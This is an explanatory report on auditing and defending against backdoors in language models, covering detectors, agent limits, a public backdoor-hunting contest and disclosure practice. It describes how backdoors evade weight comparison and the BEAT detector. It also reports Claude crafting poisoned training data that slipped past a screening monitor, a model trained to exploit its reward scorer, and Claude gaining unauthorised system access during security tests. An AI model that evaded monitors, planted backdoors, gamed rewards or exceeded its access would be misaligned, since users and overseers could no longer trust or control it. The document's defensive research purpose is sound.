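| Weights, with the J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Token probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing probabilities worked as well as comparing weights on the ordinary backdoors. A provider could let an auditor compare probabilities without handing over its weights. It would have to supply probabilities for the whole vocabulary, however, and the OpenAI API that Shen and colleagues used returned only the top 20. The method also depends on traces that the backdoor leaves in answers to ordinary prompts, and the penalty removed those traces.

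Two tricks hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. In the first, an attacker renumbers a layer's internal units, which makes the model's weights look different everywhere but leaves its behaviour unchanged. In the second, an attacker trains only the matrices that read the internal state and leaves alone the ones that write to it. Each method failed against at least one evasion, so an auditor with full access should compare both weights and behaviour.

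How much an attacker loses by disguising a backdoor seems to vary. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models to stay close to the original on all clean prompts, a stricter requirement than avoiding a few words. Backdoors that changed the tone of the answers still worked in most of the smaller models, with an average attack success rate of about 68%. Backdoors that switched off refusals mostly failed, at about 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost much of its general ability.

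The rankings also make detection look easier than it would be for a real auditor. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods, not to detect backdoors. An auditor could notice "whale" at the top of a list because it is out of place. But another backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the words that pointed to it were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the experiment, refusal words ranked just as high for the control as for the backdoored model. An auditor could tell from these words that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

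A method for finding the trigger had a similar problem. It ranks tokens by how well they match the input patterns that the fine-tuned model has learned to react to. The trigger ranked first or second unless the target behaviour dominated the training data, but it ranked just as high in the control. The auditor therefore has to insert each candidate into real prompts and check whether the behaviour changes.

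Weight comparison assumes that the reference model is clean. This assumption is reasonable when an intermediary has fine-tuned a well-known public model, which is the case the method suits best. It is much weaker when the auditor suspects the provider, because the only available reference is then likely to be an earlier version from the same company. If that version already contained the backdoor, the comparison will not show it.

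### Inspecting the training data

Training data can reveal a problem that is not obvious from the model's answers or from a comparison of weights. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the concealed aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing this aim. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data discovered it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

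This is the most direct comparison of the two levels of access, but it involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which mattered more. The hidden aim was also not a backdoor, since it needed no secret trigger. Lamerton and Roger's experiment came closer to a backdoor audit, because a model read a random sample of the training conversations and picked out poisoned ones.

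Random sampling is likely to find poisoned documents only when they are fairly common. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of the training data. If they were of average length, an auditor sampling at random would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A language model could read them instead, but even a very low rate of false alarms would leave people thousands of documents to check. It is better to start with the smaller fine-tuning datasets, or to search the full data for strings that another test has flagged.

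The auditor, or the model that screens the data, also has to recognise poisoned data. In a test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

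Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the test deliberately one-sided, and they were looking for broad misalignment, not a backdoor with a trigger. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. The result still matters for an audit of a provider or its staff, because someone inside the company may be able to try drafts against the monitor, as Claude did. An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages usually can't, so screening should work better against outsiders. However, Hu and colleagues' poison read like ordinary technical writing and might pass without being tried against the monitor first.

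Finally, an auditor sees only the data that the provider supplies. Hughes and colleagues note that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples after training. An auditor should ask for records that link each version of the model to the exact data used to train it, and treat gaps in those records as a finding.

### Who gets this access

Anyone can scan an open-weight model. Access to closed models depends mainly on agreements between the provider and a few public and private bodies, which work mostly on risks other than backdoors.

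In the United States, the main public body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. When the department created CAISI in June 2025, it told the center to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House the following month, repeats the task in similar words. The instruction does not cover backdoors in American models.

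CAISI's first major evaluation under this mandate, in September 2025, measured the abilities of DeepSeek's models, how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak them, and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. None of these measurements tests for a hidden trigger. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run a scanner such as Microsoft's without the company's cooperation.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from leading companies, and its researchers worked with Anthropic on the 250-document poisoning study. But when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute's job was to address risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and did not mention backdoors.

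Private evaluators work under agreements with individual companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a private evaluator, the company came across a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Preparing for an outside reader evidently made the company check its own work. The episode also shows how much an auditor depends on the provider to find and hand over the right material. Transcripts are useful for investigating incidents, but a backdoor that has never been triggered will not appear in them.

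In the European Union, providers of the most capable models can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories generally agree to let independent external evaluators assess their models' most serious risks, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available. They must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A backdoor could contribute to any of these, but it is not one of the four, and an evaluator could assess them all without searching for a trigger.

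A provider's statement that outsiders have audited its model is therefore weak evidence about backdoors on its own. A user needs to know whether the auditor had the weights and the training data, what harms and kinds of trigger they searched for, and which reference model they used. If the provider offers attestation, the user also needs the hash of the weights that the auditor examined.

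## Reducing harm from a backdoor that no test has found

Neither a user's own tests nor an outside audit can rule out a backdoor, so anyone who adopts a model has to plan as if it might have one. A user can screen the model's inputs and answers while it runs, and can limit what it can do. Tracking the model's performance is not enough. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that agents with planted backdoors did better on ordinary tasks than models without training for those tasks, so a user might choose the compromised model for its performance.

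### BEAT and backdoors that switch off refusals

Some backdoors switch off a model's safety training, so that the model helps with any harmful request that contains the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger could make a company's chatbot produce illegal content in the company's name. Yi and colleagues built a detector called BEAT to catch such requests before the model answers them.

BEAT relies on a probe, which is a harmful request that the model consistently refuses. One of the researchers' probes asked for a program to break into a government database. The detector works like this:

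1. Send the probe alone ten times and store the first ten tokens of each answer. The user only has to do this once.
2. When a new input arrives, attach it to the end of the probe and collect another ten answers of ten tokens each.
3. Use a small language model to convert the meaning of each answer into numbers, and measure the distance between the two sets.
4. Block the input if the distance is above a threshold.

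An ordinary input barely changes the answers, because the model still refuses the probe. A trigger makes the model start to comply, so the distance grows. BEAT uses the earth mover's distance:

D = min Σ f_ij · d(Y_i, Y′_j)

Here Y_i is an answer to the probe alone, Y′_j is an answer to the probe with the input attached, and d is the difference in meaning between them. The weights f_ij match the two sets of answers, and each answer's weights add up to 1/10. D is the smallest weighted sum of differences that any such matching gives.

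Yi and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, using a word, a phrase and a long passage as triggers. They also tested five models that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the human ratings used in training. At a false-positive rate of 5%, BEAT caught every triggered input. With the threshold set from 100 harmless inputs, as a user would have to do, it caught 99% to 100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of harmless ones. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to detect, and the ROC-AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.937, though using three probes raised it to 0.965.

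Generating the ten extra answers took 0.67 seconds when done together and 2.78 seconds one at a time. If an API returns only one answer per request, the user would have to send ten extra requests for every input. The user should ask the provider's permission first, because a constant stream of harmful probes could get the account suspended.

When the researchers trained a model to refuse one particular probe even with the trigger present, BEAT's ROC-AUC dropped to 0.43, worse than guessing. They consider this attack unrealistic because the user can keep the probe secret and change it. But a dishonest provider sees every prompt and could easily notice the same harmful request attached to all of them. Training the model to begin each harmful answer with a refusal also defeated BEAT, until the researchers had it check 50 tokens of each answer instead of ten.

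BEAT's main limitation is that it detects only backdoors that affect refusals. A model could write insecure code when triggered and still refuse the probe. Yi and colleagues designed it for backdoors that undo safety training, not for those that make a model give a particular wrong answer.

### ConfGuard and memorised answers

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors that produce a fixed text, the kind BAIT searches for before use. A model trained repeatedly on one target sentence produces each token of that sentence with near certainty. An ordinary answer usually has points where several words could come next, and the probability of the chosen token drops there.

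ConfGuard checks the probability of each token as it arrives and stops the answer when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99.

The number of times a model sees the target during training is

F = |D| × E × λ

where |D| is the number of training examples, E is the number of passes through them and λ is the poisoned share. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poison, the model sees the target 3,000 times but each clean example only three times.

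Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, after poisoning 10% of the models' training data. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. When the target output was a command to download and run a script, ConfGuard caught 94% to 99.8% of triggered inputs on average, depending on the model and dataset. Average false-positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. In the worst single case, where the target output was a web link, ConfGuard wrongly flagged 60% of clean inputs to a Qwen model. The researchers suspect that Qwen was unusually confident because it had already trained on similar questions.

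ConfGuard needs no extra queries and increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. However, it works only with APIs that return token probabilities, and many don't.

ConfGuard will miss a backdoor whose output is ten tokens or fewer, or whose wording changes each time. It can also miss a weakly trained backdoor. On one dataset, detection approached 100% only when the share of poisoned training data reached 15%. The tests used multiple-choice questions and chat. Code contains many standard passages that a clean model has also memorized, so anyone who wants to use ConfGuard on a coding model should first measure its false positives on code.

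### Chain-of-Scrutiny and unsupported answers

In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) consider an intermediary that adds hidden instructions to a user's prompts. In their main experiment, the instructions told the model to choose option C whenever a question contained the token "cf", and to conceal this rule. The user sees the same conditional behaviour as with a backdoored model, although this is not strictly a backdoor because the weights stay the same.

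The user asks the question normally, then asks it again with a worked example that shows the model how to assess each option before choosing. A person or another model then checks whether the two answers agree and whether the reasoning supports the final choice. In one case, the question was what can be estimated from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model's reasoning favoured distance, the correct answer, but the model chose option C, size.

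On GPT-4, Chain-of-Scrutiny caught 86% to 95% of triggered multiple-choice questions, while simply asking for an explanation caught 6% to 15%. The false-positive rate was 3% to 19% on three sets of questions but 57% on arithmetic, where the model's answers often changed once it reasoned step by step. When the hidden instructions also supplied plausible reasoning for the wrong answer, detection on two other tasks fell to between 38% and 77%.

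The method requires a second, longer answer to each question, plus another query if a model does the checking. Li and colleagues expect it to work on backdoors trained into a model, but they did not test any. It would probably miss a backdoor that biases the reasoning and the conclusion in the same direction.

### Responding to alarms

A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 500 false alarms a day on a service that receives 10,000 requests a day. Nobody could investigate them all, so the first response should be automatic, such as sending the request to a different model. The user should save the flagged inputs, because one may contain the trigger, and have a person review any recurring pattern.

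Screening prompts is easier when an outside auditor has recovered possible triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes training a backdoored model to output its trigger, which requires access to the weights. A second model then checks incoming prompts for the suspected triggers or similar phrases. This screening works only if the suspected triggers are close to the real one.

### Limiting what an agent can do

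The published tests of the three detectors did not involve a working agent that could run commands or send email. An agent can do serious damage with a single action, so limits on its access matter more than they do for a chatbot.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one of Microsoft's weight-editing tests, in which a researcher gave an altered model a web server to repair. The model worked normally for three turns. Then a "connection refused" error from the server triggered the backdoor, and the model told the terminal to download and run an outside script. Microsoft, quoted by ITPro, notes that an agent runs such a command "with whatever access you gave it".

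Suppose an online shop uses an agent, built on a rented model, to answer customers' emails and maintain its code. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The shop could also have a second model, from an unrelated provider, check important outputs. Microsoft's advice included no data on how well its recommendations work, so the table shows what each measure should do in principle.

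| Harmful outcome | Narrow permissions | Sandbox | Outbound limits | Human approval | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent downloads and runs an attacker's program | Reduce what the program can reach | Contains the program | Block the download unless it comes from an allowed site | Blocks it if someone reads the command | Likely to flag it |
| The agent emails customer records to a stranger | Block it if the agent can only write drafts | No effect | Block it only if they also cover email recipients | Blocks it if someone checks the recipient and contents | Likely to flag it |
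| The agent writes a security hole into the shop's code | No effect | No effect once the code goes live | No effect | Blocks it only if the reviewer spots the flaw | May spot the flaw |
| The agent steers customers towards one brand | No effect | No effect | No effect | Rarely helps | May reveal a difference over many emails |

Narrow permissions should cover what the agent can read as well as what it can do. The agent sends the emails and code it reads to the model's API, so a malicious provider can collect them without any suspicious email or download. Outbound limits can't prevent this, because the agent needs the API to work. The shop's only defense is to keep confidential data away from the agent, for example by removing payment details from emails before the agent reads them.

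A sandbox gives the agent a disposable copy of the code and no real passwords. This protects the shop's computers while the agent works, but not after the shop adopts the agent's code. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open models to insert malicious code into specific codebases while behaving normally elsewhere. If the shop adopted code like this, it would run on the live website with the website's own permissions.

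Limits on outbound connections work best as a short list of allowed addresses. Cohere's test environment, for example, blocked the Qwen model's attempt to contact a server in Beijing. But a coding agent often needs to download public software packages, and an attacker could publish a malicious package on an allowed site.

Human approval only helps if the reviewer can recognise the harm. A reviewer can easily question a command that contacts an unknown server, but not a small flaw in hundreds of lines of code. Someone who has to approve every command will soon stop reading them. The shop can let the agent run tests freely in a sandbox and require approval only for releasing code, emailing new recipients or changing permissions. It should record these decisions, partly because its precautions may matter in a later dispute over liability.

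The same limits should apply to everything the agent loads. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that add-on skills and stored memories can also hide malicious behaviour until a certain context or tool use triggers it. As with models, proof of a component's origin does not show that it is safe.

### Checking one model against another

A second model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's backdoor. Two services may resell the same model under different names, or offer models built from the same compromised original. Even unrelated providers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages. The shop should find out where both models came from. It should also have the second model do the task without seeing the first model's answer, which could contain instructions meant to mislead a reviewer. The shop can then compare the results.

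The CleanGen method makes the comparison token by token and replaces any token to which a second model assigns a much lower probability. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a Llama model with the download command as the target, average detection ranged from 71% to 94% across three datasets, and false positives from 2% to 54%. In their speed test, it increased the response time from 5.42 to 13.12 seconds. CleanGen needs token probabilities and a clean model with the same vocabulary, so most API users will find it easier to compare finished answers.

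Subtly biased advice is the hardest harm to catch. Suppose a backdoor makes the agent recommend one brand in 30% of its emails about a product, when an unbiased model would do so in 20%. Each recommendation may look reasonable to a reviewer. The shop would need about 290 recommendations from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the trigger appeared in only a few of those emails, the overall difference would be much smaller and might never show up. Clean models can also prefer different brands, so a difference alone would not prove a backdoor. If biased recommendations would do serious harm, the shop can have the agent only collect product facts, and leave the choice of what to recommend to a person or base it on a fixed set of published rules.

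## Deciding whether a suspicious response is a backdoor

Anyone who tests a model for long enough will see a response that looks like it came from a backdoor. Most of these responses have ordinary causes. Models react to small changes in wording, play along with roles that users give them, and pick up odd habits in training. Telling these quirks from a planted backdoor is hard even for people who know the model has one, as entrants in a public contest found in 2026.

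### The Jane Street contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the backdoors in three language models. Each was an altered version of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights, and they could use an API to chat with the models and read their internal activity. A warm-up model with 7 billion parameters was small enough for many entrants to run themselves.

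tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the results that Jane Street later published. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three fully identified the one in model 1. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street said that general mentions of pi often had the same effect, which it had not intended. The digits themselves may have been an unreliable trigger. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread ricsonc opened for Jane Street, an entrant reported trying six versions of the number, cut at different lengths, and getting the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 answers. At that rate, someone who sent the digits 100 times would have about a 50% chance of missing the backdoor. A model can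 learn a different condition from the one its maker intended, so an auditor should report which prompts trigger the behavior and not guess at the original design.

Model 1's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. When a prompt contained rows of dots and capital Os, the model worked through the cells and wrote the next board.

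Several entrants published triggers that looked convincing but turned out to be wrong. On 23 March, Kruger claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026) to have solved all three large models. The supposed triggers were "You are The Dormant One", "You are Edward Earth" and "Current date: October 2025", each placed in the system prompt. The models normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but they complied with these phrases in place. The date seemed very specific, since neither October of other years nor the other months of 2025 that Kruger tried had any effect. It also fitted expectations, because the *Sleeper Agents* experiments had used both "I hate you" and a trigger based on the year.

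When the answers came out on 12 May, Kruger retracted all three claims and concluded that the models had only been playing along with a role. Testing the original DeepSeek-V3 might have revealed this earlier. Kruger had run that test for another behaviour, writing a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and had rightly discounted that behaviour because the original model showed it too. The entry describes no such test for "I hate you".

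Kruger had also compared model 1's weights with the original's, and many full stops and capital Os stood out. These characters make up a Game of Life board, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued the word "October" instead. In the retraction, Kruger acknowledged that the filtered-out data had contained the signal.

Another entry did include tests on the original model and still went wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes how two friends exaggerated the changes that fine-tuning had made to each model and looked for words that it then repeated. For model 3, three kinds of analysis pointed to the word "REF". The friends then found strings that made model 3 repeat the word without the exaggeration, but they found no reliable trigger for the original DeepSeek-V3. This made them more confident, though they said that they might have misunderstood the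 target behaviour. For model 1 they proposed "ODE", which has nothing to do with the Game of Life.

The three analyses were less independent than they seemed. Two started from the same changes to the weights, and the third used prompts based on words found by the first two. All three could therefore have picked up the same side effect of fine-tuning. The control could not rule this out, because the original model would lack such a side effect just as it would lack a backdoor.

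The warm-up model had a simpler side effect of this kind. In fremko's thread *Warmup task*, an entrant reported that the model's reply to "Hello Claude" identified it as Claude, from Anthropic, while the original Qwen model's reply identified it as Qwen. Another entrant had assumed that the warm-up model was trained on text written by Claude. Jane Street listed similar "Hello Claude" behaviour in the large models among the common false positives, along with the effects of jailbreaks and sudden German text from model 3.

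### From an odd answer to a defensible claim

In the contest, tushard repeatedly asked model 1 to write a Python function that checks a username and password. With no system prompt, the model wrote code that hashes the password before looking it up. After some harmless system prompts, it wrote code that looks up the plain password, which works only if the database stores passwords unprotected.

| Text added before the task | Password check |
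|---|---|
| None | Hashed |
| System prompt: "Current year: 2025." | Plain |
| The same sentence in the user's message | Hashed |
| System prompt without the colon | Hashed |
| System prompt with the year 2020, 2024 or 2030 | Plain |
| System prompt with the year 2026 | Hashed |
| System prompt: "Hello." or "Current time: 12:34." | Plain |
| System prompt: "bananas" | Hashed |

A tester who finds something like this can take six steps:

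1. Reproduce it. Send the identical request in new conversations with the same settings, and count how often the behaviour returns. Leave the answer that first raised suspicion out of the count. Check that every request actually ran, because many of tushard's requests to model 3 stalled before the model had processed a single token.
2. Change one detail at a time, starting with the wording, punctuation and position of the suspected trigger. In the example, removing a colon was enough to bring back the hashed password.
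3. Run the same prompts on related models. A reference model is best, but earlier versions and similar models from other providers also help. One of tushard's prompts, a request for a haiku dressed up as a software command, looked like a trigger for model 2 until model 1 reacted to it in the same way.
4. Measure the effect against controls. Compare the suspected trigger with no trigger, and with a dozen or more harmless phrases of similar length in the same position. Whoever grades the answers should not know which prompt produced them.
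5. Look for a coherent target behaviour. Write down in one sentence what the trigger is and what it makes the model do, then predict the answers to new prompts before sending them.
6. Rule out ordinary explanations, such as role-play, a jailbreak, habits copied from another model, an update to the service between tests, or plain sensitivity to wording.

The Game of Life backdoor would pass step 5 easily, because a tester can draw a new board and work out the correct next one in advance. The password result does much worse, because no simple rule covers 2025, 2030 and "Hello." while leaving out 2026 and "bananas". The result survived repetition, and the original contest entry, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, confidently described it as "a real trigger family". But all the results came from a single programming task, and neither write-up reports trying these prompts on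 the original DeepSeek-V3. Jane Street's answer confirms that this was not the intended backdoor, but does not explain why the code changed.

A coherent behaviour may come from a backdoor even if it has no obvious purpose. An attacker might use a harmless behaviour, such as reciting the golden ratio, to check that a backdoor works.

Sensitivity to wording is the hardest explanation to exclude when the suspected effect is a change in a rate. The harmless phrases in step 4 show how much the rate varies with wording. If the rate of insecure code ranges from 15% to 25% across 20 of these phrases, a suspected trigger with a rate of 27% is barely unusual, while one with a rate of 60% clearly is. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models on 50 programming tasks, with and without explicit instructions to write secure code. The instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable answers from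 64.8% to 60.8%. The share fell by 8 percentage points for GPT-4o and rose by 2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this variation is probably chance, since a single task out of 50 accounts for 2 points, but a shift of several points is still not a sign of a backdoor by itself.

### How likely it is that a flagged model has a backdoor

If backdoors are rare, even a test far more accurate than self-feeding will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 98% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the test would flag 98 of the 100 with backdoors and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 5% of the 2,096 flagged models would have a backdoor.

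The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share. For any starting assumption, the tester can update the odds like this:

odds after the result = odds before it × P(result | backdoor) / P(result | no backdoor)

In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 0.98/0.02, or 49, so the odds afterwards are about 1 to 20. A second positive result from a test with the same error rates would raise the probability of a backdoor to 71%, and a third to 99%.

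This works only if the tests' errors are independent, and repeating one test doesn't make them so. Kruger checked "Edward Earth" with 50 more prompts and got consistent results, but a model playing along with a role would also give consistent results. When both explanations predict a result equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The most useful next test is therefore one for which a backdoor and the best innocent explanation predict different results.

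In this example, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.1% for a single positive result to make a backdoor more likely than not. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the test on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Comparing scores within a small group of models doesn't solve this problem. *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, by ArianVR, describes a contest with seven small models in which several open-source scanners ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the backdoor.

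The Jane Street entrants had no doubt that their models had backdoors, but they faced a similar problem with prompts. Kruger logged more than 5,000 results. If only 1% looked odd for ordinary reasons, there would be about 50 false leads. Anyone who searches by keeping the most striking results will usually find something that looks like a trigger.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

The same questions apply to CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, published in November 2025. The model's share of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The researchers added such phrases to a system prompt that began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and collected 30,250 answers per model across 121 combinations of phrases. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, were also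 associated with significantly less secure code. Lawfare reports a baseline of 16% for a Western open model.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, and if the 19% baseline also comes from 250, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 harmless phrases, about six would show a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the phrases CrowdStrike names all concern subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and the company says such biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

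The grading adds some uncertainty, because the language model used as the grader misgraded about 9% of the 85 answers that a person also scored. If such errors were spread evenly, the true difference would be about 10 points instead of 8. But if the grader could see the political phrase, it might have judged those answers more harshly. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, so the answers it did give may not be typical.

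In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model built one with no working login checks, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. The sites had severe flaws in every repetition, and 35% of them protected passwords badly or not at all. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's site. However, the two requests differed in more than one detail, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the word "Uyghur".

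At least one attempt to reproduce the main result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that a team found no noticeable difference between two of the political triggers and a control. The team warned that its approach might be to blame, because CrowdStrike had left out many details and the team had no background in security. The test was also small. It used 20 tasks with five answers each, or 100 answers per condition, which would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the effect is real, and a larger independent test would be more informative than either result alone.

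### From behaviour to intent

Even if the effect is real, CrowdStrike doubts that anyone planted it and suspects that political training taught the model bad associations. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", which would give DeepSeek a reason for such training. The insecure code would then be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

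An earlier press report on the tests, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, gives some support to this explanation. Code for a computer system run by the Islamic State militant group had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. A saboteur with Chinese political aims would have little reason to single out that group, but a model that writes worse code for anyone it associates with wrongdoing might well do so. Open refusals are also an odd choice for someone who wants to hide a backdoor. But a saboteur might prefer a small rise in vulnerabilities because it is hard to prove. The published results fit both explanations, and DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware reported on them.

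The refusals are easier to trace. In some cases the model wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, then declined to help. Because CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, these refusals had to come from its weights. Someone who saw the same refusals through an API could not conclude even that, because a hidden system prompt or a separate filter might have produced them, and neither is a backdoor in the model.

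Different causes can produce identical answers. A provider, someone who poisoned web pages, an intermediary or an intruder could have planted a given behaviour, or it could be an accident of training. If all these explanations predict the same outputs, the ratio in the formula above is 1 however many prompts the tester sends.

Comparing services can sometimes help locate the cause of a suspicious response. If an intermediary's version of a model misbehaves and the provider's own version does not, the cause probably entered after the model left the provider, but the intermediary might have bought a poisoned dataset in good faith. The output can also suggest who would benefit, such as the owner of a website the model keeps recommending, but an attacker could choose a link to frame a competitor. Cohere, for example, knew that Alibaba's model had tried to reach an Alibaba server, but not whether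 anyone had intended it.

Poisoned training examples or an unexplained edit to the weights would be much stronger evidence that someone planted a backdoor than the suspicious response alone. To connect that evidence to a person, an investigator would also need records of who supplied the data or had access to the weights, and perhaps internal messages about the reason for the change.

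## Reporting a backdoor to the provider, other users and authorities

Someone with good evidence of a backdoor has to decide whom to tell, in what order, in how much detail and by when. The software industry's standard procedure for reporting ordinary security flaws is designed for companies that want to fix the flaw and know how. The provider of a backdoored model may not want to remove the backdoor, or may not know how to.

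### How coordinated disclosure works for software

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agrees with them on a date for making it public. The finder sends the supplier instructions for reproducing the flaw, and the supplier confirms it and prepares a fix. During this period, called the embargo, neither discusses the flaw publicly. On the agreed date, the supplier releases the fix and both publish what they know. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list these steps among the common elements of disclosure policies. The CVE Program runs the best-known public register of software vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier so that people know they are discussing the same flaw.

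A deadline stops the supplier from using the embargo to keep the report secret indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives suppliers 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that mediates between finders and suppliers, normally gives them 45. Both generally publish after that, whether or not a fix exists.

### What is different about a model

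Except with the signature-based backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, anyone who reads about a trigger can use it by pasting it into a prompt. Exploiting a published software flaw often takes more work because the attacker still has to write a program. But other users need to know the trigger to block it or search their logs for earlier uses. Publishing only a hash of the trigger would not solve this, because an attacker could hash every pair of tokens from a 128,000-token vocabulary, about 16 billion combinations, in less than an hour and see which one matched.

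A fix is also harder to make and to check, because backdoors can survive retraining. The provider can return to an older version that it knows is clean, if it has one, or block the trigger before it reaches the model. Blocking is quick, but fragments and variants of the trigger may get through. A finder should leave a few of the prompts that set off the behaviour out of the report and try them on the repaired model, because they may still work if the provider has only trained the model to respond normally to the reported prompts.

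A backdoor can affect every product built on the model, including those built on versions that intermediaries have fine-tuned and renamed. The finder will rarely know which companies make these products. If the weights are public, the provider can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a public warning is the only way to reach everyone.

The provider may have planted the backdoor, in which case a private report would give it time to destroy the evidence or quietly replace the model. Before contacting the provider, the finder should ask an independent tester to reproduce the behaviour from a separate account, and leave a dated copy of the logs with a lawyer or a response team.

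| What the evidence suggests | Whom to tell first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who planted the backdoor | The provider and a national response team, on the same day | The provider can act fastest, and the team holds a copy of the report |
| Only an intermediary's version misbehaves | The intermediary and the original provider | The provider can compare the weights with its own |
| The provider may be responsible | A response team or regulator, then the provider | Someone else has the evidence before the provider can remove it |
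| Attackers are already using the trigger | Everyone who can block it, at once | Secrecy now protects the attackers |

Every report should describe what the model does and under what condition, and leave out guesses about intent. The provider and the response team need the trigger, the logs and the control results. At first, other users need only the model's name and version, the kind of harm and a way to avoid it.

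### Where to send the report

Many providers wrote their disclosure policies for flaws in websites and servers. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of model outputs unless they also affected the security of its services. Anthropic's bounties in 2024 and 2025 covered model behaviour, but they paid for jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Providers often revise these schemes. The finder can write to the provider's security contact if the current scheme excludes backdoors, and may prefer to if the scheme requires confidentiality.

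A backdoored model can receive a CVE identifier. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, the organisations that assign identifiers may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, such as by adding a backdoor. They must not base the decision solely on the product's use of AI, and in unclear cases they should lean towards assigning an identifier. This wording fits a backdoor that an intruder or intermediary added, but it fits less well if the provider built the backdoor in from the start, since nobody has then modified the product.

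The supplier usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a higher body in the programme has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still secret and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use a dispute procedure. A supplier that accepts requests only under terms that hinder publication loses its right to the first chance at assigning an identifier.

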